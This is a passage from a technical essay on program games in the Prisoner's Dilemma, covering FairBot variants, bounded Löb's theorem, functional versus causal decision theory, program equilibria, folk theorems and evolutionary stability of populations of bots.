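Cooperating is better in both rows if w is greater than 1/2. A causal decision theorist who cares that much will cooperate with FairBot even after the search is over. But they will also cooperate with DefectBot and get 0 points, so they can be exploited. The engineer has also changed the game by changing what the agent cares about. Schwarz's proposal is a sensible way to build cooperative agents for a world with few FairBots, but it doesn't show what a player with the original payoffs should do.

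Schwarz also objects that functional decision theory makes an agent responsible for too much. In one of his examples, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, you probably wouldn't exist. You would rather be miserable than not exist, so the theory recommends having them. Playing against FairBot doesn't by itself raise this problem, because FairBot responds only to the agent whose code it has read.

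His most serious objection is that the theory requires an agent to consider mathematical impossibilities. A program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so the agent's procedure could not have given a different output. Suppose the agent in fact cooperates with FairBot and PA proves it. Then PA also proves both "if the agent defects, it gets 1" and "if the agent defects, it gets 3", but only because the "if" part is false. Functional decision theory needs to accept the first conditional and reject the second, and ordinary logic doesn't distinguish between them. Schwarz says that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves identify the treatment of such suppositions as the theory's main open question.

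The question was still open in 2026, when a critic argued that functional decision theory gives no definite advice. To apply it, the critic said, you have to know which other computations would change if yours did, and nobody has explained how to tell. If two calculators are identical except that one prints a minus sign exactly where the other doesn't, it isn't clear whether they run the same algorithm. A predictor who uses a rough model of you raises the same problem.

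One defender replied that the calculators are the same in the relevant sense, because knowing what one prints tells you what the other prints. Another described two players whose programs are written in languages that are identical except that upper-case and lower-case letters are swapped. Translating between the languages provably never changes what a program does. So a player can suppose that its own program cooperates, deduce that the other does too, and compare the result with what follows from supposing that its own program defects.

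FairBot is an unusually good case for this reply. If the agent always returns a move, PA can prove what that move is by following the computation, so a FairBot that searches long enough cooperates exactly when the agent does. FairBot's code specifies how its move depends on what PA proves about the agent, so nobody has to judge whether the two programs are similar. The critic's complaint about vagueness is much stronger against predictors who merely tend to guess right. But the problem of impossible suppositions remains, since even with FairBot the agent has to reason about an output that its program doesn't give. Defenders point out that the agent doesn't know which output that is while it is still deliberating, and that causal theorists also have to explain which possible situation counts as the closest one in which the agent acts differently.

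The critic also repeated the distinction between useful dispositions and rational acts, using an example from the philosopher William MacAskill. You can take the left box for free or pay $100 to take the right one. A nearly infallible predictor put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would take the right one. You see the bomb. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box anyway, because agents who would do so almost never find a bomb there. Defenders judge this policy by the odds before the prediction, when taking the left box saves $100 and the risk of a bomb is about one in a trillion trillion. The critic thinks those odds are irrelevant to someone who can see the bomb.

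The FairBot requirement is less drastic. Suppose the agent can see FairBot's move before choosing its own, and copies it. If PA proves that the agent cooperates, FairBot cooperates and the agent copies that, so PA can prove that "if the agent provably cooperates, it cooperates". By Löb's theorem the agent provably cooperates, and both players get 2. If a fault made FairBot defect, the agent would see this and defect too. To meet the requirement in this version of the game, an agent only has to turn down a third point when it sees that FairBot has cooperated. A causal decision theorist still considers that a mistake, but the agent loses one point and still gets 2.

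## Which versions of FairBot must an agent cooperate with?

The FairBot of the earlier sections searches for proofs in PA with no time limit. Other versions can stop at a fixed proof length, use different axioms, or run the opponent's program instead of proving things about it. An agent may reach mutual cooperation with some versions and not others, so the FairBot requirement isn't well defined until we say which ones it covers.

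### Cooperation that FairBot can't prove

Even the original FairBot defects against some agents that cooperate with it. Let E be the program, introduced in the discussion of the payoff argument, that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent. PA can't prove that E cooperates, so FairBot defects and E gets 0.

If E instead plays a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1, both players get 2, because PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom and so proves in one line that E cooperates. The two matches differ only in FairBot's axioms, and E makes the same move for the same reason in both.

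Some agents do worse than E does. Barasz and colleagues point out that it is easy to write a player whose move no theory PA+n can prove, such as one that cooperates if and only if PA+ω, which combines the axioms of every PA+n, is consistent. This player cooperates and gets 0 from every FairBot in the tower. Programs that always return a move avoid this problem, provided that FairBot searches long enough to follow their computations.

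The requirement is therefore partly about legibility, meaning how easily others can prove what an agent will do. A decision theory specifies which option an agent should choose, but usually not how to write the code that makes the choice. Two agents could follow the same theory and both choose to cooperate with FairBot, yet one could get a payoff of 2 and the other 0 because their programmers wrote them differently.

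A supporter could limit the requirement to legible agents. Logical decision theories already suggest this limit, since if an agent knows that PA can't prove it will cooperate, it does better to defect and get 1. But then an agent that follows the best possible theory may be right to defect against FairBot if it isn't legible. The supporter could say instead that a rational agent would make itself legible. That is advice about which program to be, though, and causal decision theory gives the same advice to any agent that can still choose its program.

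### How long must FairBot search?

A FairBot that runs on a real computer must limit its proof search, so let FairBotₖ be the version that considers only proofs of at most k characters. Critch counts characters instead of lines because a proof of three lines could contain a line too long for any computer to store.

If k is 0, FairBotₖ finds no proofs and defects against everyone, like DefectBot. For larger k, it still defects against any opponent whose cooperation can't be proved within the limit k sets. An agent that cooperates with a FairBot that defects against it gets 0, so it is unreasonable to require cooperation with FairBotₖ for every k.

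Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what FairBotₖ does against a copy of itself when k is very large. All of them either expected both copies to find no proof and defect, or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. The usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't settle the question, because each step of its argument produces a longer proof, and the last one might not fit within k characters. Critch proved a version that keeps track of the lengths, and the case that matters for FairBot is as follows:

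**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose PA proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true. Then there is a threshold t such that PA proves p(k) for every k greater than t.

Let p(k) be "FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy". The theorem's premise then holds by FairBot's definition, so FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy for every k above the threshold.

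The theorem holds because the extra lengths grow slowly:

- Joining a proof of "if φ then ψ" to a proof of φ adds a fixed number of characters.
- Applying a general result to one particular k adds roughly as many characters as k has binary digits.
- Proving that a proof exists takes longer than the proof itself, but Critch expects it to be longer only by a constant factor in systems designed for easy checking.

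The proof uses a self-referring statement ψ(k), which is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a short proof, then p(k)". A proof counts as short if its length is below a limit that grows faster than the number of digits in k, but much more slowly than k.

1. Suppose ψ(k) has a short proof. Then there is also a fairly short proof that it has one. Joining the two gives a proof of p(k), which fits within k characters if k is large.
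2. By the theorem's premise, p(k) is then true. So if ψ(k) has a short proof, p(k) is true, which is ψ(k) itself. PA has now proved ψ(k) for all large k at once.
3. That proof has a fixed length, and applying it to one value of k adds only about as many characters as k has digits. So for large k, ψ(k) has a short proof.
4. By line 2, p(k) is true.

The theorem doesn't specify how large t is. Checking every string of k characters becomes infeasible at fairly small k. Even an alphabet of two symbols gives about 10⁹⁰ strings of length 300, so a practical FairBot would need a better way to find proofs.

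Critch extends the result to pairs of programs with different code and different limits. A proof about an opponent has to mention the opponent's code, so he gives each program an extra allowance that depends on the length of that code. If proof checking takes as little work as he expects, a little over 6ℓ² characters is enough for an opponent whose code has length ℓ, or just over six million characters for 1,000 symbols of code. With this allowance, any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the other's cooperation will cooperate with each other if both limits are above some threshold.

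However, the threshold depends on the pair of agents, and no limit is high enough for every cooperative opponent. A very short program can run a very long computation before it cooperates, and there may be no proof of its cooperation within the limit. A sensible requirement is therefore that an agent cooperate with FairBotₖ when k is large enough for that agent.

### Agents that can work out FairBot's answer

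Another difficulty is that, when FairBot's search is limited, an agent with a faster computer can run the whole search itself and learn FairBot's move before choosing its own. Gary Drescher described the general problem in 2010 under the name "agent simulates predictor".

In Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has little computing power but can reason about the agent's code in general terms. The agent can simulate the predictor in full, so it works out whether the opaque box contains the million, treats the answer as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can tell that the agent will do this, so it leaves the box empty. An agent that reasons the same way against FairBot gets 1, while CooperateBot, which doesn't reason about its opponent at all, gets 2.

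*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two exact cases that carry over to FairBot if we replace the sums of money with 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agent looks for a proof that one of its moves leads to a payoff of 3, then 2, then 1, then 0, and makes the first move for which it finds a proof. One player uses PA, and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound.

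In the case that goes well, FairBot searches in PA without a limit, and the agent searches in ZFC up to some large limit.

1. The agent's search is finite, so PA can prove which move it makes by following the computation.
2. ZFC proves this fact and also proves that PA is sound. It therefore proves that the agent cooperates if and only if PA proves that it cooperates, which is FairBot's condition for cooperating.
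3. The two moves therefore match, so a consistent ZFC doesn't lead the agent to a proof of 3. The agent does find a proof that cooperating leads to 2.
4. The agent cooperates. PA proves that it does, so FairBot cooperates too, and each gets 2.

In the other case, the theories are swapped, and FairBot searches for proofs in ZFC up to a limit while the agent searches in PA without one.

1. FairBot's search is finite, so PA can prove FairBot's move by following the computation.
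2. If FairBot cooperates, PA proves that defecting leads to 3, and the agent defects.
3. If FairBot defects, the agent finds no proof of 3 or 2. It finds a proof that defecting leads to 1, and defects.
4. ZFC has a short proof of all this, so FairBot finds that the agent defects. FairBot defects, and each gets 1.

The agent in the second case can search for longer, but its axioms are too weak to connect FairBot's conclusion with the agent's own move. A commenter on the post suggests that defecting might be right, since the agent can't prove that ZFC is consistent. As with the same argument for program A, doubts about consistency would justify defection only if an inconsistency were more likely than not.

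The agent in the second case loses a point because it holds FairBot's move fixed when it compares its own options. Working out FairBot's move doesn't cause the loss by itself, since an agent that works out FairBotₖ's move and copies it still reaches mutual cooperation for large k, by the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

Giving the agent stronger axioms solves the problem against a given FairBot, but two agents can't both use this fix against each other. If each agent's theory proved the other's consistent, each would also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem both would be inconsistent.

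Another remedy is for the agent to choose a policy before it works out the prediction. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) does this with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the algorithm briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy. It then runs the algorithm for longer and applies the policy to what it has learned. This works if the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice.

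He nevertheless calls the method "a dirty trick", because it doesn't specify how early the agent should choose. An agent that chooses too soon relies on probabilities that are close to nonsense, but it has to choose before it knows the prediction. A commenter argued that no general rule could fix this, because the agent would have to know in advance which information to ignore.

The best policy against FairBot also changes when FairBot relies on probabilities instead of proofs. Suppose it cooperates whenever it assigns a probability of at least 95% to the agent's cooperation. The agent then does best by cooperating just over 95% of the time, which earns about 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.05 points, compared with 2 for always cooperating.

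An agent that learns from experience can learn to defect against a weak predictor. Suppose the agent usually defects but occasionally cooperates at random to see what happens. The predictor can't foresee these experiments, so it defects in those rounds too. The agent therefore gets 0 each time it cooperates and 1 each time it defects. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a theory that avoids this by substituting whole strategies into a model of the situation, including the part that represents the prediction. Against FairBot, the theory then assigns a value of 2 to "always cooperate" and 1 to "always defect".

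An agent that follows the theory gets this problem right if it learns to use the correct model. But the post also reports a counterexample to an earlier proof that such an agent does at least as well as every strategy it considers. A replacement conjecture was still open, and the post's author suspected it was false.

*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* suggests that the problem may be unfair because the agent's algorithm may matter as well as its choice. The predictor can only predict agents below a certain complexity. One reply is that a predictor that learns from experience would work out the agent's policy over a long series of matches, whatever the agent's code. The objection has some force for agents like E, which cooperate and get 0. It doesn't apply to the agent that searches in PA, because FairBot predicts that agent correctly.

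### Stronger and weaker axioms

FairBots with different axioms often cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that two FairBots will cooperate if their theories both include the same theory in which the proof of cooperation works. A FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" even cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent".

An agent should not be required to cooperate with the FairBot that assumes PA is inconsistent, though. Its theory proves some false statements, although it is consistent if PA is. For example, an agent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent will in fact defect, but FairBot's theory proves that the agent cooperates. FairBot therefore cooperates, and the agent gets 3. Programs that always return a move can't exploit FairBot this way, because PA can prove what they do. For idealised players, the requirement should cover only FairBots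 with sound theories.

Even that is too much to ask, as a family of programs called WaitFairBot shows. For each number K, the rule is

WaitFairBot_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K)),

where □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. In words, WaitFairBot_K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K for all sufficiently large K. They left out the proof because it had grown too long, but the chain of worlds shows why the result holds.

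1. PA+K is inconsistent at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone there, exactly as DefectBot does.
2. A modal agent's move at any world depends only on moves at lower worlds. Up to world K, the agent therefore treats WaitFairBot_K as it treats DefectBot.
3. If the agent defects against DefectBot, it does so at every world above some height. If K is above that height, the agent defects against WaitFairBot_K at world K.
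4. At each world above K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates only if the agent cooperated at world K and at every world in between. The agent defected at world K, so WaitFairBot_K always defects.

The following table shows WaitFairBot₁ against two FairBots with different theories. Each cell gives FairBot's move and then WaitFairBot₁'s.

| World | FairBot in PA | FairBot in PA+2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, D | C, D |
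| 1 | D, D | C, D |
| 2 | D, D | C, C |
| 3 and above | D, D | C, C |

For every K, a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. So each WaitFairBot has some agent that cooperates with it, but a modal agent that cooperates with all of them must also cooperate with DefectBot, which makes it exploitable.

A supporter of the requirement could say that WaitFairBot isn't really a FairBot, because it checks for consistency as well as looking for a proof. But if PA+K is consistent, the check always succeeds, and WaitFairBot_K cooperates exactly when its theory proves that the opponent cooperates. Its rule differs from FairBot's only if PA+K is inconsistent, which almost nobody expects. Program A's defender complained that the program was being judged on a case that almost nobody expects, and FairBot's supporters weren't persuaded.

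Perhaps an agent should give up on some FairBots. The program in *Yet More Modal Combat* does this by cooperating only when its strong system proves that the opponent cooperates and its weak system doesn't. A critic in the comments pointed out that, to cooperate, FairBot must prove that the program cooperates, and hence that the weak system doesn't prove FairBot's own cooperation. Any theory that proves this also proves that the weak system is consistent, so this approach excludes FairBots whose theories can't prove that consistency.

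The program does worse than the critic's condition suggests. Let the weak system be PA, and suppose a FairBot with a sound theory cooperates with the program. FairBot must have found a proof that the program cooperates. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA proves that FairBot cooperates, and the program defects. But then FairBot's theory has proved something false, which a sound theory can't do. The program and FairBot therefore always defect against each other, however strong FairBot's theory is.

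The post mentions a variation that does better, in which both systems use the same axioms but the weak one stops at a much shorter proof length. Like the limited search proposed in the 2013 thread, this gives up cooperation only with FairBots that have small limits. The program gains one point from each CooperateBot and loses one with each of these FairBots, so it comes out ahead if it meets more of the former.

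### Running the opponent instead

A FairBot can simulate its opponent instead of using proofs. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result. When two of these play each other, each runs the other, which may run the first again, and so on. Each level has a chance ε of stopping the process by cooperating, so it ends after about 1/ε levels on average. Every level above copies that cooperation, and each player gets 2.

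An agent that always cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot gets 2. An agent that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise:

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

Cooperating is better than defecting if ε is less than 1/2. Randomizing between them doesn't help, because an agent that cooperates with probability p has an expected payoff of 1 + 2ε + p(1 − 2ε), which is then highest when p is 1. The random cooperation lowers the ε-grounded FairBot's expected payoff against DefectBot to 1 − ε, while FairBot gets 1.

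*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the ε-grounded FairBot and the original FairBot cooperate with each other. If PA proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so the ε-grounded FairBot does too, either by copying FairBot or by chance. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, and both programs therefore cooperate.

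PrudentBot needs a small change before it will cooperate with the ε-grounded FairBot, which fails its test by sometimes cooperating with DefectBot. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot accepts a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some probability θ. Both programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and gets 1 + 2ε, while the ε-grounded FairBot gets 1 − ε. Oesterheld finds these results reassuring because programs that different people designed in different ways can still cooperate with each other. CliqueBot still doesn't cooperate with any of them.

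Simulation also avoids the complaint that FairBot unfairly punishes agents for what they would do if PA were inconsistent. Apart from its random cooperation, the ε-grounded FairBot responds only to what its opponent's program returns, without having to prove anything about it. A version of E that stops looking for contradictions after a fixed time and then cooperates gets 2, even if every proof that it cooperates is too long for a bounded FairBot.

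Program B, which defects against FairBot, also does well here. B cooperates if PA proves "if B cooperates, the opponent cooperates" and doesn't prove "if B defects, the opponent cooperates". To run B, we have to limit its proof searches. Against a random opponent, we can read "cooperates" as "is certain to cooperate".

1. The first statement has a short proof, because the ε-grounded FairBot either copies B's cooperation or cooperates anyway.
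2. Suppose B found a proof of the second statement. B would then defect, and the ε-grounded FairBot would copy the defection with probability 1 − ε. The statement would be false, so a sound PA can't prove it.
3. B therefore cooperates, and both players get 2.

B still gets 3 from CooperateBot, and it never considers how its opponent treats other agents. Theorem 4.10 shows that no modal agent of rank 0 can both follow such a rule and achieve mutual cooperation with the original FairBot. The conflict arises because FairBot requires a proof that its opponent cooperates, and an opponent that rewards actual cooperation doesn't force the same choice.

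Running the agent's program may even change the advice of causal decision theory. If the ε-grounded FairBot runs the agent's code, the agent can't tell whether it is choosing in the real match or inside the opponent's simulation. Suppose it cares about the real payoff either way, and gives probability s to being in the simulation. There, cooperating causes the opponent to cooperate, which is worth 2 points. In the real match, cooperating costs 1 point. Cooperating is therefore better if

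2s > 1 − s, or s > 1/3.

Each match contains one real run of the agent and, on average, 1 − ε simulated runs. If the agent treats every run as equally likely to be its own, its probability s of being in a simulation is (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is more than 1/3 exactly when ε is less than 1/2. A causal decision theorist with these beliefs cooperates exactly when cooperation has the higher expected payoff. The original FairBot gives the agent no such reason to cooperate when it finds a proof without running the agent, so causal decision theory could meet the requirement for the simulating FairBot but fail it for the original.

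The ε-grounded FairBot simulates its opponent, so it has to wait for the opponent to finish. If an agent thinks for a year before it cooperates, simulating it on the same hardware also takes a year. A proof that the agent will cooperate might take only a few lines, so the original FairBot, which looks for such a proof, can cooperate with slow agents if their code is easy to analyse. The ε-grounded FairBot can cooperate with agents whose code is hard to analyse, provided they run quickly.

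## Do equilibrium results favour programs that cooperate with FairBot?

The FairBot requirement concerns an agent whose opponent is already FairBot. But someone chose FairBot and could have submitted another program. If FairBot were the only sensible choice, a good decision theory would have a special reason to do well against it. Game theorists usually judge such choices by asking whether they form an equilibrium.

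*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player could gain by switching programs while the others keep theirs.

### Checking the pairs

To check a pair, one first works out the most any program could get against each member. FairBot, PrudentBot and CliqueBot are unexploitable, so no program can get more than 2 against them. The same is true of program A from the 2013 discussion, which cooperates with copies of itself but defects against FairBot.

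| Opponent | Highest possible payoff against it | Programs listed here that get it |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | DefectBot, CliqueBot, PrudentBot, A |
| DefectBot | 1 | DefectBot, CliqueBot, FairBot, PrudentBot, A |
| CliqueBot | 2 | an exact copy |
| FairBot | 2 | CooperateBot, FairBot, PrudentBot |
| PrudentBot | 2 | FairBot, PrudentBot |
| A | 2 | A |

Two programs form an equilibrium if each appears in the other's row. Six pairs pass:

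- FairBot with FairBot
- PrudentBot with FairBot
- PrudentBot with PrudentBot
- CliqueBot with an exact copy
- A with A
- DefectBot with DefectBot

CooperateBot and FairBot both get 2, but they don't form an equilibrium because the player who submitted FairBot could get 3 by switching to DefectBot. FairBot and DefectBot don't form one either. No program does better against DefectBot than FairBot does, but the player who submitted DefectBot could get 2 instead of 1 by switching to FairBot.

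FairBot and A get 1 each when they meet, and either player could get 2 by switching to a copy of the other's program. If both switch at once, they each get 1 again.

Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium, but so are two programs that would defect against FairBot, and so are two DefectBots.

Which pairs count as equilibria depends on the definition. Tennenholtz requires only that no switch would raise a player's payoff. Critch describes a program equilibrium as a pair in which any switch would lower it, a much stricter condition. A player facing FairBot can switch from FairBot to CooperateBot and still get 2, and a player facing DefectBot can switch from DefectBot to FairBot and still get 1. Of the six pairs, only the two CliqueBots meet the stricter condition, because any change to the text of one makes the other defect.

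No program that ignores irrelevant differences in its opponent's text can pass the stricter test, because the opponent's author could always add a comment to the code and get the same payoff. Passing requires the sensitivity to exact text that makes CliqueBot so brittle.

### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs players can get in some program equilibrium. His result is a folk theorem, a name that game theorists first used for similar results about repeated games. It applies to any finite game, and it relies on two conditions:

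- Payoffs are *feasible* if the players can get them by each choosing moves with some fixed probabilities, independently of one another.
- Payoffs are *individually rational* if each player gets at least as much as they could still get if everyone else did their best to hold them down.

**Folk theorem for program games.** The payoffs that players can get in a program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational.

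In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst you can do to another player is defect, and they can still get 1 by defecting too. Each player must therefore get at least 1. Suppose the first player cooperates with probability x and the second with probability y. Their expected payoffs are

first player: 1 − x + 2y,

second player: 1 − y + 2x.

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Both players get at least 1 point as long as neither cooperates more than twice as often as the other.

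| First player cooperates | Second player cooperates | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | always | 2 | 2 |
| always | 60% of the time | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| always | half the time | 1 | 2.5 |
| never | never | 1 | 1 |

All four outcomes are possible in equilibrium. Oesterheld gave the 60% case as an example in his interview with Filan. Both players submit the same program, which checks whether the two programs' texts match and which player it is acting for. If the texts match, it always cooperates for the first player and cooperates 60% of the time for the second. If they don't match, it defects. The first player might dislike getting an average of only 1.2, but would get at most 1 by submitting any other program.

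Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved another folk theorem in 2010, for players who can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments. Barasz and colleagues list it among the results that followed Tennenholtz's. Such commitments don't need source code. The working paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. A shop then gains nothing by undercutting the others, so the shops can cooperate at their customers' expense by all charging what a monopolist would.

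### Can programs that run each other do the same?

Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that compare texts, so one might hope that more robust programs would have fewer equilibria, perhaps only fully cooperative ones. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies programs that run their opponents and so treat opponents that act alike in the same way.

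The simplest example is the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move. It responds to a single simulated move, like a player in a repeated game who remembers only the last round. A program that ran two simulations whenever it didn't stop immediately would start nearly two new simulations, on average, for each old one, and the process might never end.

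Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive:

1. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. It counts how many come before the first number below ε, and treats this count as the number of rounds already played in an imaginary repeated game.
2. If the count is zero, the program makes its opening move.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each of these runs has a lower count, so the process eventually stops.
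4. The program now has a full history of imaginary rounds, and it chooses its move in response.

If all the players receive the same random list, these programs can achieve any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than they could get if the others acted to minimise their payoff. This includes payoffs that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

If each player has only a private list, some equilibria disappear. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally, but any of them can try to run off with 14. The other two can stop him by both hiring a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. Without a shared list, the two honest pirates detect a cheat independently, so sometimes only one hires the lawyer. A pirate who cheats three quarters of the time then gets more than 10 on average, whatever punishment the others choose,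 so equal sharing isn't an equilibrium for these programs.

This problem doesn't arise in games where each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the players' moves. Cooper and colleagues prove that private lists are enough in such games, for any feasible payoffs that give each player strictly more than the punishment payoff. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here is one of these games, as the formulas for x and y show.

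Programs that never compare texts can therefore sustain the unequal 60% arrangement. The first player's program cooperates in every imaginary round and the second's in three rounds out of five, and each defects for good once the other departs from this pattern. If the first player's program instead defects with a small probability q, the first player gains q points on average. But if ε is small, the second program detects a defection with a probability of about q or more and then stops cooperating. The first player loses at least about 1.2q points on average as a result, so defecting leaves it worse off.

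Even if we only allow programs that respond to behaviour, the equilibria range from nearly mutual defection to full cooperation and include many unequal outcomes.

### From equilibrium to expectation

Provably cooperating is the best reply to FairBot, but the folk theorem gives no reason to expect the opponent to submit FairBot. A player who knows only that the opponent is rational and that the two programs will be in equilibrium can't tell whether to submit FairBot, program A, or one of countless CliqueBots. If the two players guess differently, they will often each get a payoff of 1.

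Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe the same difficulty for repeated games, where folk theorems allow so many equilibria that players need a way to choose among them. They also point out that program equilibrium doesn't address how the agent itself should reason, because it only requires the people who submit the programs to be rational. Program equilibrium therefore can't settle what an agent should do once FairBot has read its code.

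### The objection from stability

In the 2013 discussion, the participant who asked why a good decision theory had to cooperate with FairBot also argued against the requirement. Any version of FairBot, however it is written and whatever its limit on proof length, forms an equilibrium with any unexploitable program that reaches mutual cooperation with it, and no other equilibrium is better for both players. But infinitely many equilibria without FairBot are just as good for both players, so there seems to be no good reason to prefer this one.

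The critic added that FairBot's equilibria are worse than some of the others in one respect, because they are unstable. By the definition the critic used, an equilibrium is stable if, whenever one player switches to another program with some tiny probability, two things are true:

- The other player still has nothing better to submit.
- The player who switched does strictly worse.

Two identical CliqueBots pass this test. Suppose the first player submits some other program with probability δ. That program gets at most 1 against CliqueBot, so the first player loses at least δ points on average. The second player gets at least 2(1 − δ) + δ = 2 − δ by staying with CliqueBot, and at most (1 − δ) + 3δ = 1 + 2δ by submitting anything else, so CliqueBot is better if δ is less than 1/3.

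Two FairBots fail on both counts. If the first player submits CooperateBot instead of FairBot with probability δ, it still gets 2. The second player can then do better by switching to PrudentBot, which gets 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against FairBot, for an average of 2 + δ.

The critic then imagined a large population of programs that meet at random and multiply according to their payoffs, with occasional mutations. A population of identical CliqueBots would preserve itself, because any mutant would get at most 1 while the rest got 2. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots could appear and spread by chance, since they do as well as FairBots. Once there were enough CooperateBots, DefectBots would appear and exploit them, and the population would end up defecting, unless a clique happened to take over first.

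The critic thought that starting with PrudentBots wouldn't help. PrudentBots can mutate into FairBots without lowering their payoff as long as there are no CooperateBots to exploit, and they don't defect against most exploitable programs. For example, suppose a program defects if its opponent's text is exactly DefectBot's and otherwise cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with this program because it passes PrudentBot's test, but a DefectBot written slightly differently would get a payoff of 3 against it.

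### How many CooperateBots does it take?

The first part of this story is right. CooperateBots can spread among FairBots, and DefectBots will profit if CooperateBots become common enough, but that means very common. Let c, f and d be the shares of CooperateBots, FairBots and DefectBots in the population, adding up to 1. Their average payoffs are as follows.

| Program | Average payoff |
|---|---|
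| CooperateBot | 2c + 2f |
| FairBot | 2c + 2f + d |
| DefectBot | 3c + f + d |

DefectBots do better than FairBots only if CooperateBots outnumber FairBots. When the first DefectBots arrive, nearly everyone else is a CooperateBot or a FairBot, so CooperateBots must make up more than half the population for the DefectBots to do better. The other programs get a payoff of about 2, while a DefectBot gets 1.6 if CooperateBots make up 30% of the population and 2.2 if they make up 60%.

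CooperateBots never do better than FairBots, so their share of the population can reach one half only by chance. They do strictly worse whenever there are any DefectBots, which take points from CooperateBots but not from FairBots. If mutation keeps producing a few DefectBots, the share of CooperateBots therefore tends to fall long before it gets near one half, even though the DefectBots themselves do badly.

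PrudentBots make the drift even harder. They get 3 from CooperateBots, as DefectBots do, but they also get 2 from FairBots and from each other, where DefectBots get 1. A PrudentBot does better than a DefectBot as long as any FairBots or PrudentBots remain, so an increase in CooperateBots helps PrudentBots first. The critic is right that other exploitable programs would get past PrudentBot's test, but those programs would also have to make up more than half the population before DefectBots could profit.

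Program A is open to the same kind of drift as FairBot. It defects against CooperateBot, but it cooperates with E, which, as long as PA is consistent, cooperates with everyone, even DefectBot. E could spread among copies of A without losing payoff, just as CooperateBot can among FairBots, and DefectBots would benefit once E made up more than half the population.

### Is mutual defection the stable end point?

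Even if DefectBots do take over, their equilibrium is no more stable than FairBot's by the critic's own definition, because it fails both conditions. If one player submits FairBot instead of DefectBot with probability δ, that player still gets 1 against DefectBot, so it doesn't do worse. The other player can now get 1 + δ by submitting FairBot, compared with 1 for DefectBot.

The same is true in a population. A FairBot gets 1 against each DefectBot and 2 against another FairBot. In a population of DefectBots with a share f of FairBots, FairBots therefore average

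(1 − f) + 2f = 1 + f,

while DefectBots average 1. A single FairBot has no advantage, but as soon as there are two, they do better than everyone else. CooperateBots among FairBots don't have this advantage, because they do no better however many there are.

A takeover by DefectBots can't last, even if CooperateBots start as a large majority. While DefectBots are present, CooperateBots do worse than FairBots, so the ratio of CooperateBots to FairBots keeps falling. Once there are fewer CooperateBots than FairBots, DefectBots do worse than FairBots and begin to decline. In a large population that grows in proportion to its payoffs, DefectBots can win permanently only if FairBots die out and nothing like them appears again.

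But other programs share this advantage with FairBot. Copies of A also get 1 from DefectBots and 2 from each other, and so do identical CliqueBots. If several such groups grow among DefectBots at the same time, and none cooperates with the others, the largest has the highest average payoff. Which group ends up in the majority then depends on which got a head start. FairBots do have one advantage of their own, because differently written FairBots belong to the same group, whereas every rewritten CliqueBot has to start a new one.

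This advantage matters even more when there is no population and two strangers submit programs. Suppose each writes a CliqueBot, choosing among n equally natural versions. The programs match with probability 1/n, so each player expects 1 + 1/n points. With ten versions that is 1.1 points, compared with 2 for each player if both submit FairBot. CliqueBot's stability is therefore useful only to players who have already agreed on a text.

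Standard equilibrium concepts don't measure this difference. Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist at his group's poster found it strange that the group had no formal definition of robustness, and Oesterheld agreed that the notion was intuitive. In practice, people can also agree on a clique beforehand. Filan recalled a tournament in which each entrant could submit three programs and bet on the winner. He realised too late that he should have entered one program to win, bet on it, and made his other two cooperate only with it.

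### What if reading the opponent has a cost?

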